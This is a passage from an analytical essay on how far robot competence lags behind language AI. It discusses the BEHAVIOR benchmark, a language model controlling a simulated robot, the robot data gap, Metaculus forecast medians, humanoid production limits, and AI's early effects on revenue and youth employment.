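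He and colleagues also show how misleading selected successes can be. Their system completed 40.9 per cent of the public test cases, but the figure rose to 79.5 per cent when they counted a case as solved if any of their past runs had solved it. A company that films every attempt and publishes the best ones makes the same selection. Self-scored results can also differ from official ones. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that a system called A²-MEAS scored 45.4 per cent on the public cases and succeeded at least once on 88 of the 100 tasks. The entry under that name scored 32.0 per cent on the organisers' hidden cases. He and colleagues' public and hidden scores were nearly the same.

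Their entry was a *world action model*, which learns to predict future video as well as movements. The third-placed team also used one. He and colleagues think ordinary vision-language-action models often represent space poorly, and they cite experiments in which training on video prediction improved a robot's actions even when the robot predicted no video while acting. So some of the recent progress came from learning how scenes change, which text describes only roughly.

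BEHAVIOR has two large limitations as a test of embodied competence. The demonstrations use the same seven homes as the test, so only the arrangement of objects is unfamiliar, whereas Figure's robots entered homes that were new to them. BEHAVIOR also runs in a simulator, which only approximates physical effects such as how a wet plate slides. Some outside tests use real robots, including RoboArena, which He and colleagues mention. Its evaluators, who work in different places, compare two programs without knowing which is which. This prevents favouritism, but it only ranks the programs, so one could come first and still be unreliable.

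### A language model at the controls

Larchenko and colleagues' own model did badly on some tasks, so they let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra operate the simulated robot. Ten days before the 2026 deadline, they were rebuilding the tools for this different kind of controller.

Astra had three tools. One showed it the camera images, one gave the 3D position of anything in them, and one moved the robot to a goal such as "gripper here, open". An ordinary control program worked out the joint movements. Before the test, Astra practised each task on separate training cases. It tried a difficult part, compared its attempt with human demonstrations, reset the scene and tried again, then wrote instructions for later copies of itself. The model's weights stayed the same, so everything it learned was in its notes and its record of the session.

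On the 14 tasks the team gave it, Astra's average Q-score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the team's own model. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because the team had practised 27 tasks and picked those where Astra did better in trials or where their own model scored about zero. But another team, whose work He and colleagues describe, used Astra for all 100 tasks with knowledge prepared from the demonstrations, and it completed 37 per cent with one attempt at each. With so few attempts, the true rate could be about 28 to 47 per cent, but even 28 per cent is more than twice what the best purpose-built robot model had managed a year before.

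This result is roughly what we would expect if language comes first. If a model that learned mainly from text and images can work out how to cook a brisket with a pair of robot arms, progress in language will shorten the wait for capable robots. The result is the best evidence so far that language ability contributes to physical skill.

Not all of Astra's advantages in the simulator would carry over to a real kitchen, though. The simulation paused while Astra thought, but a real pan of milk would boil over in that time. A typical attempt by Larchenko and colleagues' version took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events, and cost tens of dollars. Its position measurements were accurate to about a thousandth of a millimetre, which no household camera can match. It had no sense of touch, but the simulator also left out many of the small slips that make touch useful.

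### Coffee and model kits

The results for whole tasks come from quite different tests:

| System | Homes | Who scored it | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure's humanoids, 2026 | 30 real and unfamiliar | Figure | 56% |
| BEHAVIOR winner, 2025 | Simulated | Organisers | 12.4% |
| BEHAVIOR winner, 2026 | Simulated | Organisers | 48.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra with prepared knowledge, 2026 | Simulated | Its own team | 37% |

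None of them amounts to making a pot of coffee in a stranger's home, as the coffee test requires. Ai and colleagues come closest on one part of it, reporting that π0.7 can reliably use an espresso machine in a variety of environments without extra training for the task. But the test also requires a robot to find the kitchen from the front door, recognise an unfamiliar coffee maker, search the cupboards for filters and notice if the jug is dirty. A model that could not make toast from a single command would probably get stuck on one of these steps. In the BEHAVIOR task of setting up a coffee station, two specially trained versions of Larchenko and colleagues' model had Q-scores of only 0.27 and 0.37.

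Newman's laundry milestone has not been reached either. Figure's robots worked in more houses than he asked for, but he wanted them to do the laundry consistently, and folding towels is only the last step.

Forecasters have also proposed a milestone that would show both reading and manual precision: assembling a model kit from its printed instructions. Robots seem further from the precision than from the reading. BEHAVIOR includes two tasks that require attaching parts: fixing a camera to a tripod and making cabinet doors. Larchenko and colleagues tried them eight times, with their own model in control and Astra stepping in when that model got stuck, and scored zero every time. These tasks give no credit for a partial attachment, and a model kit would also need its parts fully attached to work.

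### A hundred thousand years of data

The *robot data gap* is the shortage of recorded physical action for training robots, compared with the text available for training language models. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated its size in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an August 2025 editorial for *Science Robotics*. By his estimate, a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the material used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest set of data he knew of from remotely operated robots covered about one year.

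Round numbers that Goldberg doesn't give himself lead to much the same figure. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, a token is three quarters of a word, and a person reads 200 words a minute:

15 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.75 / 200 ≈ 5.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> minutes ≈ 107,000 years

The estimate assumes a person who reads 24 hours a day. Someone who read for eight hours a day would need about 321,000 years, so the estimate is accurate only to within a factor of a few.

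Goldberg then divides the 100,000 years of data by the rate of collection. If robots gather one year of data per year, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as a chatbot will arrive in 100,000 years. His editorial aims to find a faster way, so he doesn't offer this as a forecast. The calculation rests on several assumptions, some weaker than others.

One assumption is that a model learns as much from an hour of robot movement as from an hour of reading, but nobody knows how the two compare. Goldberg suspects that robots will need more data than language models because physical skill is more complex. But an hour of robot data also contains far more numbers than an hour of text, since it includes several video streams and the position of every joint. Another assumption, that a robot has to learn everything from robot data, is already out of date because vision-language-action models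 start with networks trained on data from the internet.

The result depends most on the assumed rate of data collection. A thousand robots recording eight hours a day would collect 333 years of data a year and close the gap in about 300 years. A million would close it in under four months. If collection began at one year of data and doubled annually, the total would pass 100,000 years in the seventeenth year. The calculation shows that today's recording sessions are far too slow, but predicting when capable robots will arrive also requires a forecast of how many robots will be recording.

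It may also overstate what particular skills require. The BEHAVIOR demonstrations total 81 days of continuous recording, and the best systems trained on them finish nearly half of 100 chores. But those chores are in seven known houses. Learning to do any chore in any house could take more data, and nobody has measured how much more.

### Four ways to get more

Of the four sources of robot data Goldberg considers, remote operation gives the most exact recordings, because the robot logs every joint position while the operator works. It is also dull and slow. Goldberg told The Robot Report that eight hours of work yields eight hours of data (*Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots*, 2025).

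Simulation is much cheaper, and it works well for walking, flying and backflips but badly for handling objects. When a gripper closes on a glass, the result depends on tiny deformations and on friction that varies with invisible features of the surface, and an error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop it. A backflip involves only brief contact with a hard floor. This difference helps explain why robots that can do a backflip often struggle with a glass of water. The weakness of simulation for handling objects is also a reason to be careful with BEHAVIOR scores.

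YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video by Goldberg's estimate, much of it showing people cooking, stacking and folding. But the video is two-dimensional, so software can follow a hand roughly but can't recover the exact path of each finger in three dimensions. Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to solve this soon. Even if someone did, all of YouTube would fill only about a third of the data gap he describes, and most of it doesn't show people handling things.

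Goldberg would prefer engineers to first make a robot good enough at one job to sell, using whatever conventional methods work. The robot would record data as it worked, and engineers would use the data to improve it and prepare it for related jobs. Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort parcels, collected 22 years of data in four years this way. That is far more than the one-year dataset in Goldberg's comparison, though all of it concerns parcels. Goldberg co-founded the company, so he has a stake in this approach, but he acknowledges that its machines drop a package a few times an hour and need people to help.

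A parcel-sorting robot can start out narrow because its customer only wants parcels sorted. It's less clear who would buy a household robot that can only load a dishwasher. Starting narrow therefore suits warehouses and roads better than homes, and general household skill might come last.

### What video leaves out

Figure and Tesla hope that videos of people will supply much of the missing data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argued that robots cannot become dexterous this way. He called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match human workers at manual jobs within decades.

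He begins with the successes of machine learning. In speech recognition, engineers prepared the sound before giving it to the network, although many people believe the network learned everything from raw data. The engineers used methods from the telephone industry, which had spent decades finding out which parts of a voice a listener needs. The network could learn to recognise words because these methods kept the necessary information. If they had filtered out the consonants, no amount of data would have allowed the network to recover them.

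Video doesn't record force. Two people may hold a wet glass in ways that look identical while one grips it twice as hard, and a network trained on the video has no way to learn which grip to copy. Remote operation has a similar defect, since the operator feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. Brooks quotes Benjie Holson, his colleague at the warehouse-robot company Robust.AI, on the resulting limits: no force feedback at the wrists, fingers that mostly just open and close, no sense of touch, and precision of perhaps one to three centimetres.

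This is a strong argument about what video contains but a weaker one about what robots can learn, for two reasons. First, a robot with sensors in its hands can find the right grip by trial and error, even if it learned the general movement from video. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a system that uses touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palms, so at least one of the companies Brooks criticises no longer relies on sight alone. Second, many chores need less touch than people assumed, as the robots that attempted Holson's own list of chores showed.

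Figure's 30-home test doesn't refute Brooks either. Its recordings of human behaviour made a large difference, but the tasks were tidying, folding towels and making beds. Holson had already said that folding doesn't need much wrist force or sensitive fingers. A fairer test of Brooks's claim would use tasks where success depends on force, such as opening a tight jar or changing a light bulb. Goldberg said that no robot could change a light bulb in September 2025.

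### Does more data reliably help?

Developers of language models can plot a model's errors against the amount of training data and extend the curve to estimate how good a larger model will be. Companies have used these estimates to justify spending billions on the next model. If robots improve along a similar curve, closing the data gap is mainly a matter of money. Otherwise, a company could record training data for ten years and its robots might still be clumsy.

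The evidence from 2026 shows that data often helps, but nobody can yet extrapolate from it to a robot for every home. Figure's comparison has only two points, with and without the human recordings. Ai and colleagues found that more varied data improved π0.7 when the data came with detailed labels, including the speed and quality of each recorded attempt. Without such labels, a model tends to blend good and bad technique. Labels that identify failures can let it learn even from those, so the value of an hour of robot data depends partly on how it is labeled.

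Larchenko and colleagues improved their 2025 model's Q-score on the old tasks from 0.260 to 0.371. They credit longer training, demonstrations of 50 more tasks, a better model and bug fixes, but can't say how much each contributed. They also added 70 recordings of people rescuing the robot from failed attempts at the coffee station. The Q-score was 0.367 with the recordings and 0.267 without them, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

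### Fifteen thousand parcels, one steering wheel

Driving is the only demanding physical skill that machines already perform commercially among the general public. Google began testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2009. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, opened a paid taxi service near Phoenix, Arizona, in December 2018, at first mostly with a safety driver on board, and opened rides without one to the public in October 2020. Commercial service thus began nine years after the first tests, and public rides without a safety driver began after eleven. Even Brooks now treats human-level city driving as something people have come to expect from robot taxis.

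Household robots might take less time, because today's engineers start with vision models and chips that Google didn't have in 2009. But driving has advantages that housework lacks. A car needs only a few controls, for steering, speed and braking, while the robot in BEHAVIOR needs 21 numbers for every movement. Ordinary drivers use the same controls as the machine, so every human journey in a car with cameras can become training data. Roads also have lanes, signs and written rules. The most important difference is that a car only has to touch the road, while a household robot has to touch almost everything it works on. Most of Goldberg's and Brooks's objections concern what happens when a robot touches something.

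Waymo also launched its service before its taxis were fully autonomous. When a taxi encounters something unfamiliar, a person can guide it remotely. Robot makers could sell household robots with similar support, with a remote worker taking over when a robot can't find, say, the coffee filters. That would put robots in homes sooner and collect the data they need, but a robot that needed such help to make coffee would not pass the coffee test.

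## How many years forecasters put between the two

The closest thing to a forecast of the timing gap comes from two questions on Metaculus, a site where anyone can make a prediction and revise it later. Both questions ask when a single AI system will meet four conditions, but only the harder one requires a body, because the system has to build a model car. For each question, the site combines the forecasts of more than a thousand people into a median, a date with half the probability before it and half after it. The number of years between the two medians is only a rough measure of the gap.

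### Montezuma's Revenge and a model Ferrari

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posed the easier question. Its early wording appears under an older title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. To count, one system has to:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver medal
- score at least 90 per cent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, or on comparable questions that people answer that well
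- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

The harder question asks for the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet with play money, gives the criteria in full. One system has to:

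- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which participants can send text, images and audio files, and the judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour people and expose the machine
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 car, or something equivalent, by itself, when given suitable actuators and instructions that a person could read
- answer at least 75 per cent of the questions correctly in every subject of a knowledge test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and 90 per cent on average across subjects
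- solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, counting only its first answer to each

In both cases the system must be "unified", which rules out a bundle of specialised programs. For example, it should be able to identify the car's parts while fitting them, or explain its reasoning on an exam question.

Either question can close without a public test if the developers make a confident and credible statement that their system can meet the conditions, so the harder one could close without any outsider having seen the car.

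A single successful assembly also counts. This fits the timing gap, which is measured from one first demonstration to another. But building a kit on a workbench tests only a small part of physical skill. The developers can choose the robot's arms and tools, and the robot never has to find its way around an unfamiliar house.

### From more than five years to three

The earliest pair of medians below comes from copies of two Metaculus questions, the easier one and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), made three weeks apart in August 2025. Anthony's page shows both medians for October 2025. The rest come from the Metaculus question lists of June and October 2026. Where the site gives only a month, the calculation uses the middle of that month.

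| Date of the copy | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 | 5.2 years |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 years |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | 4.6 years |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3.2 years |

The gap shrank by two and a half years in the year to October 2026. The median for the harder question moved about 2.6 years earlier, to November 2030. The median for the easier one moved 44 days earlier, which slightly offset the narrowing. Forecasters had given an earlier date for the harder question before. A copy of it that Metaculus users could see by February 2025 had a median of April 2030, so forecasters pushed the date back by about three years and then reversed most of that change.

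Forecasts for the easier question have a longer history of being wrong. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* records a median of 18 October 2025. Both dates passed with the question still open. From October 2025 to June 2026, the median moved eight months later, so it stayed about two years away. In early April 2026, for example, the Metaculus median was 11 April 2028.

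This is odd, because AI improved a great deal during those months. Forecasters may have been predicting when somebody would run the tests, as well as when a machine could pass them. A Manifold user who bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 gave *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified system" rule as the reasons. An AI company has little to gain from making its best model play an old Atari game, and the Loebner contest no longer exists. The harder system might even arrive first, if a company builds a robot that can assemble the Ferrari and never runs the game test.

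### A date that had already passed

Metaculus also publishes a lower quartile, the date with a quarter of the probability before it, and an upper quartile, the date with a quarter after it. In the copy of 26 October 2026, the lower quartile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, more than a month earlier.

Forecasters may have believed that a suitable system already existed. In the early wording, the answer is the date on which the developers publicly describe the system and its capabilities, even if it is judged to meet the criteria later. If testers show in 2027 that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026, can do everything on the list, the answer could be a date in September 2026. The copy doesn't show how many forecasters had Astra or any other system in mind.

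Some of the probability may also come from people who made a forecast years ago and forgot about it. The August 2025 copy had 0.1 per cent of the probability before March 2020. But old forecasts can't explain the whole change. In June 2026 the lower quartile was 11 November 2026, and it then moved seven weeks earlier, so someone must have made new forecasts or revised old ones.

If a weakly general system did exist by late September 2026, the gap from then to the harder question's median is 4.1 years instead of 3.2. The forecasts are also very uncertain. The middle half of the probability for the harder question runs from March 2028 to October 2036. That range starts before the easier question's upper quartile, November 2029, so the forecasts are consistent with a gap of a few months or of eight years.

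### Why subtracting the medians can mislead

A difference between two medians is not the same as the median difference. Imagine three equally likely futures:

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 2027 | 2035 | 8 years |
| Future B | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| Future C | 2034 | 2036 | 2 years |
| Median | 2028 | 2035 | 2 years |

Subtracting the medians gives seven years, although the gap is two years or less in two of the three futures. Averages don't have this problem, because the average gap always equals the difference between the average dates. But a small chance of a very late date can move an average by years. If a forecaster gives 2031 a 90 per cent chance and 2090 a 10 per cent chance, the median is 2031 and the average is almost 2037. This may partly explain why Manifold, which reports an average, had an expected year of 2036 for the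 harder question in April 2026.

The harder question also has a harder language test. Let L be the date when a machine first meets the conditions on conversation, knowledge and coding, and R the date when a robot first builds the car. Leaving aside the requirement for one unified system, the date of the first general AI system is

G = max(L, R)

If L is 2031 and R is 2029, the car causes none of the delay. And G tends to be late even when L and R aren't. If each has an even chance of happening by 2030, and the two are independent, the chance that both happen by then is

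1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

so the median of G is later than 2030 even though L and R both have a median of 2030. Subtracting the easier question's median from the harder one's will therefore usually overstate how far robots are behind.

Some forecasters answered only one of the two questions. In August 2025, the forecasts gave a 2.3 per cent chance that weakly general AI would arrive after 2200 or never, but only 1.4 per cent for the much harder system. A careful person would find it hard to defend giving the harder system the better chance of arriving by 2200.

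In another question in the October 2026 copy, forecasters directly estimated how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people. The median was 28.1 months. Adding that to September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for a system that can build a model car. A forecaster could consistently expect this order, because a superintelligence might be a program in a data centre that nobody has connected to a robot. But only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for the first general AI system, so the order may result from combining different groups.

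The median answer to the direct question has also been much steadier. It fell from 32.8 to 28.1 months in the year to October 2026, while the difference between the other two medians fell from about 68 months to 38. Asking forecasters directly about the delay between a language milestone and a robot milestone would be a better guide to the gap than subtracting one median from another.

### Forecasts about robots alone

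Questions about robots alone avoid the problem of the harder language test. In June 2026, Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* had a median of 13 August 2030. That was 2.1 years after the weakly general AI median of the same month, less than half the difference in the table. Only 19 people had forecast, though. A computer may also be easier to assemble than a model car because its parts are standardised. The question's page lists standardised parts as a reason for an earlier date, and precise work with several components at once as a reason for delay.

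Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* is closer to embodied competence, because the robot must do a wide range of chores in ordinary American homes with high reliability. In December 2025, bettors put the chance of this before 2030 at 49 per cent. That implies a median around the start of 2030, a little over two years after the October 2025 median for weakly general AI. A reliable robot would come after a first demonstration, so these bettors seem to expect a shorter gap than the Metaculus pair suggests. They may be too optimistic, given that nine months later Figure's robots completed 56 per cent of a few selected chores.

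Forecasters also became more optimistic about robots while the gap shrank. In October 2025, Metaculus (2024) gave a 45 per cent chance of a commercial general-purpose robot before 2030 that costs under $20,000 and learns new tasks from video. By July 2026, the chance had risen to 74 per cent. This suggests that the harder question's median moved earlier partly because of robots, not only language. Some of the rise concerns price, though, as many robots already cost less than $20,000, and a cheap robot isn't necessarily a capable one.

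The forecasts place the two milestones two to six years apart. The low figures come from small groups or play-money bets, and the high ones from a method that tends to exaggerate. Forecasters in late October 2026 can reasonably be read as expecting a gap of about three years, if the physical milestone is a first demonstration of skilled manual work on a workbench. Matching an ordinary person's competence in any home would probably take longer, because it requires more than the model car task does.

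### Experts who disagree about the office

Surveys of experts could provide a check, but they often leave out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and *superforecasters*, people with very good records of prediction, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the survey defined AGI as AI that beats the top tenth of professionals at 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The experts' median year for its arrival was 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100.

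The institute's date is about 17 years later than the Metaculus median of June 2026 for a system that can also build a model car. The institute's definition sets a much higher standard for office work, since a system could meet all four Metaculus conditions and still be worse at tax law than a good tax lawyer. But the definition doesn't cover robots, so the date doesn't help predict how much longer they will take.

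Other forecasters expect machines to take over office work much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They had just read METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent.

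The estimate is uncertain, since METR would not be surprised by any total speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thinks the update is in the right direction but goes too far. The AI Futures forecasters expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, while thezvi puts the chance of this slightly under 50 per cent. He also warns against confusing the date when an AI has an ability with the date when it affects the physical world. The Metaculus medians in the table predate the November update.

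Forecasts of office automation thus range from about even odds before 2028 to a median of 2050. This disagreement about one milestone is several times as large as the gap Metaculus forecasters put between the two. Someone can reasonably be fairly confident that robots will reach the second milestone three or four years after the first, yet have almost no idea when the first will arrive.

According to Lee, the last of the nine predictions for the coming year in Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* is "AGI 2027", with no definition. Benaich scores his own predictions, and counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But without resolution criteria for this one, he and his critics could agree a year from now on everything that AI can do and still disagree on whether it came true.

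In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. The underestimates are a good reason to treat 2050 as a late estimate.

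If forecasters have underestimated progress in software but been roughly right about robotics, the gap may be longer than they predict, because language competence would arrive sooner and embodied competence would not. The gap would be shorter only if they had underestimated progress in robotics even more.

### Whether capable software brings capable robots

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that an AI able to do every remote job would already have the skills to operate a robot. Remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, which require spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and doing all of them also requires real-time control and the ability to keep learning. His view differs from economists' usual picture of automation, which treats office work and manual work as separate.

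Binder believes that suitable machines have existed for a long time. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. He also points to amputees who farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Since a person can do this much with a hook, he infers that today's robots are limited mostly by how they are controlled.

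The hook is a persuasive example, but its users can feel the pull of the cable and use the rest of their body to help. In the T-shirt test, even experienced operators sometimes failed with unfamiliar robot arms. They might have improved with practice, and an AI might too, but that would take time.

Binder's argument also starts from a very high standard, an AI that can do *every* remote job. Even if Binder is right that robots will follow soon after such an AI, they may not follow soon after the first AI that can do a lawyer's or an accountant's job. A machine could have full language competence and still be poor at animation or at controlling anything in real time. GPT-6 Astra did well with a simulated robot, but the simulation paused while the model thought. Part of the gap people now see between language and robots may turn out to be a gap between language and the rest of remote work.

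A very capable AI could also help by doing the research. It could design better networks, write simulators and study every failed grasp, but some of the work would still require robots to touch things. Let *s* be the years of thinking and programming that a robotics project needs, *p* the years of building and testing, and *k* the factor by which AI speeds up the first part. If the parts follow each other, the project takes

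T = s/k + p

Suppose the thinking (*s*) takes six years and the physical trials (*p*) take four. An AI that makes the thinking ten times as fast cuts the project from 10 years to 4.6, and even an infinitely fast one cuts it only to four. Better simulation or running more robots at once could reduce *p*. How much the gap shrinks therefore depends on how far AI can replace physical trials, which is hard to predict because simulators are weak at modeling how robots handle objects.

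Safety tests are difficult to skip. If a standard allowed a household robot to cause no more than one serious injury per 100,000 hours, testers would need about 300,000 hours without one to be 95 per cent confident that the robot met it. A hundred robots working day and night would take about four months. If an update changes how the robots move, the testers may have to begin again. Such testing has little effect on the first demonstration, since one robot can build one model car under supervision, but it can delay robots reliable enough for people to accept in their homes. On the Metaculus question about cheap general-purpose robots, users list actuator reliability and safety certification among the relevant factors.

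Rivière and Denain (2026) similarly warn in the Epoch AI report *Where Autonomy Works* that a task that looks solved in a demonstration may be "brittle in deployment". So even if AI research brings the first demonstration much closer, the gap may shrink less when measured by reliability.

### From one robot to ten million

Software can be copied, but each robot has to be manufactured. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Epoch AI's Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months. At that rate, factories would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend, because the starting number is tiny and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots can't yet do much useful work.

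They therefore ask what would happen if humanoids could suddenly do most manual tasks. In comparable past cases, such as weapons production in the Second World War, a surge in demand multiplied the annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. American fighter plane production, for instance, went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold. Synthetic rubber is a less encouraging example because the United States needed four years to build that industry from almost nothing, even with wartime urgency and government money.

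Building new factories is the first delay. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more, while converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles.

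Parts are the second delay, especially precision *reducers*, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs about six:

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

The supply of cycloidal reducers, another type, is two million a year, and each robot needs four, so the limit is again 500,000 robots a year. These limits assume that no other industry buys reducers. More dexterous hands could require three or more times as many reducers per robot. But good software can make up for simple hands, and reducer production can grow because reducers are much easier to make than computer chips.

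Denain and Rivière combine the delays in a scenario where demand surges at the end of 2027. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would require unusually good luck. Reaching 10 million would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them.

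Even 10 million robots a year is small compared with the billions of people who do physical work. At that rate, making one for each of a billion workers would take 100 years. If production doubled every year, it would take less than seven. So the gap between wide use of language AI and wide use of robots depends heavily on whether production keeps growing after the first factories open.

Binder used 2017 US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and most of their output went into making more machines. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Today's economy grows more slowly because new factories need human workers, whereas in Binder's scenario the workers are machines that factories can make.

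He doesn't expect this pace at the start. In his model of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. This is more than Denain and Rivière consider likely by 2030, mostly because their assumptions differ from his. They assume that human engineers and workers run the expansion, and they set aside robots building robots, while Binder starts with an AI that can do any job.

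Binder also argues that a few years of slow adoption hardly matter if nobody knows whether such an AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for estimating when the economy will be fully automated, but not for estimating the gap between the two milestones, because those few years are most of it.

Where robots are used first may depend on price. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks. If the same robot did two hours of housework a day, it would take 500 days to pay for itself, even if the household valued the chores at $30 an hour. Factories and warehouses can also keep people away from the robot and give it the same task all day. Robots may therefore be common at work for years before many people have one at home, even if the first convincing demonstration takes place in a home.

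## What effects AI has had without an agreed milestone

In December 2026, informed people were still arguing about whether any machine was generally intelligent. AI had clearly affected society by then, but whether those effects count as large depends on the standard used. The standard could be as low as noticeable effects on work, security or politics, or as high as transformative AI in Karnofsky's rough sense, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.

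Evidence that AI has cleared the low bar fits both the view that impact comes before recognition and the view that *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into everyday use, is slow. These views differ on speed, so the most useful figures show how quickly the effects are growing and whether people who try AI tools get more done with them.

### Users and revenue

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025, according to OpenAI announcements collected in ITHome's Chinese news report *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). By autumn 2026 it had 1.2 billion, or about one person in seven worldwide. More than 100 million users pay, including those on business plans, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

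A weekly user may have drafted a contract or asked for a pancake recipe, so these numbers measure how many people use AI but not how much it changes their lives. They also come from OpenAI, which claims that ChatGPT now handles about a fifth as many searches as Google. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that the company hasn't explained how it made the comparison.

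Anthropic's revenue figures are better confirmed. The company had to file a prospectus with American regulators before selling shares to the public, and investors can sue if a prospectus misstates revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives revenue of $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024, $4.59 billion for 2025 and $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, 14 times the revenue for the first half of 2025. According to Mediasat, Anthropic took in $17 billion in its latest quarter, more than in the first half of the year.

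Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of 2026 was $693 million, or about 4 per cent of revenue, which suggests that the company was not growing by selling below cost. Its prospectus reports a total loss of $80.7 billion for the period, but most of that is an accounting charge that arose because the company's value went up, and the operating loss excludes it.

OpenAI's revenue is much less certain. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, says it brings in $10 billion a quarter, or $40 billion a year. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Companies often calculate this figure by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve, so for a growing company it will exceed past sales. But the difference here is large, and outsiders can't yet check either number.

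If both quarterly figures are right, the two companies together take in about $108 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of a world economy worth more than $100 trillion. Revenue leaves out the benefit to the roughly eleven in twelve ChatGPT users who pay nothing, but even if the true value were ten times the revenue, it would be about 1 per cent of world output. The growth is evidence against slow diffusion, at least in how quickly businesses buy AI, but the total is far too small to meet the high bar.

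### Fewer jobs for 22-year-olds

The most discussed evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford economists used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, to follow the same employers from January 2021 to June 2026. These employers together employed between 3.5 and 5 million workers in any month. The economists divided occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks.

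From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 per cent. The headline result follows from these two numbers:

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19

Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI was 19 per cent below the level it would have reached had it kept pace with the other jobs. The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. It opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, rather than because more of them left or lost their jobs.

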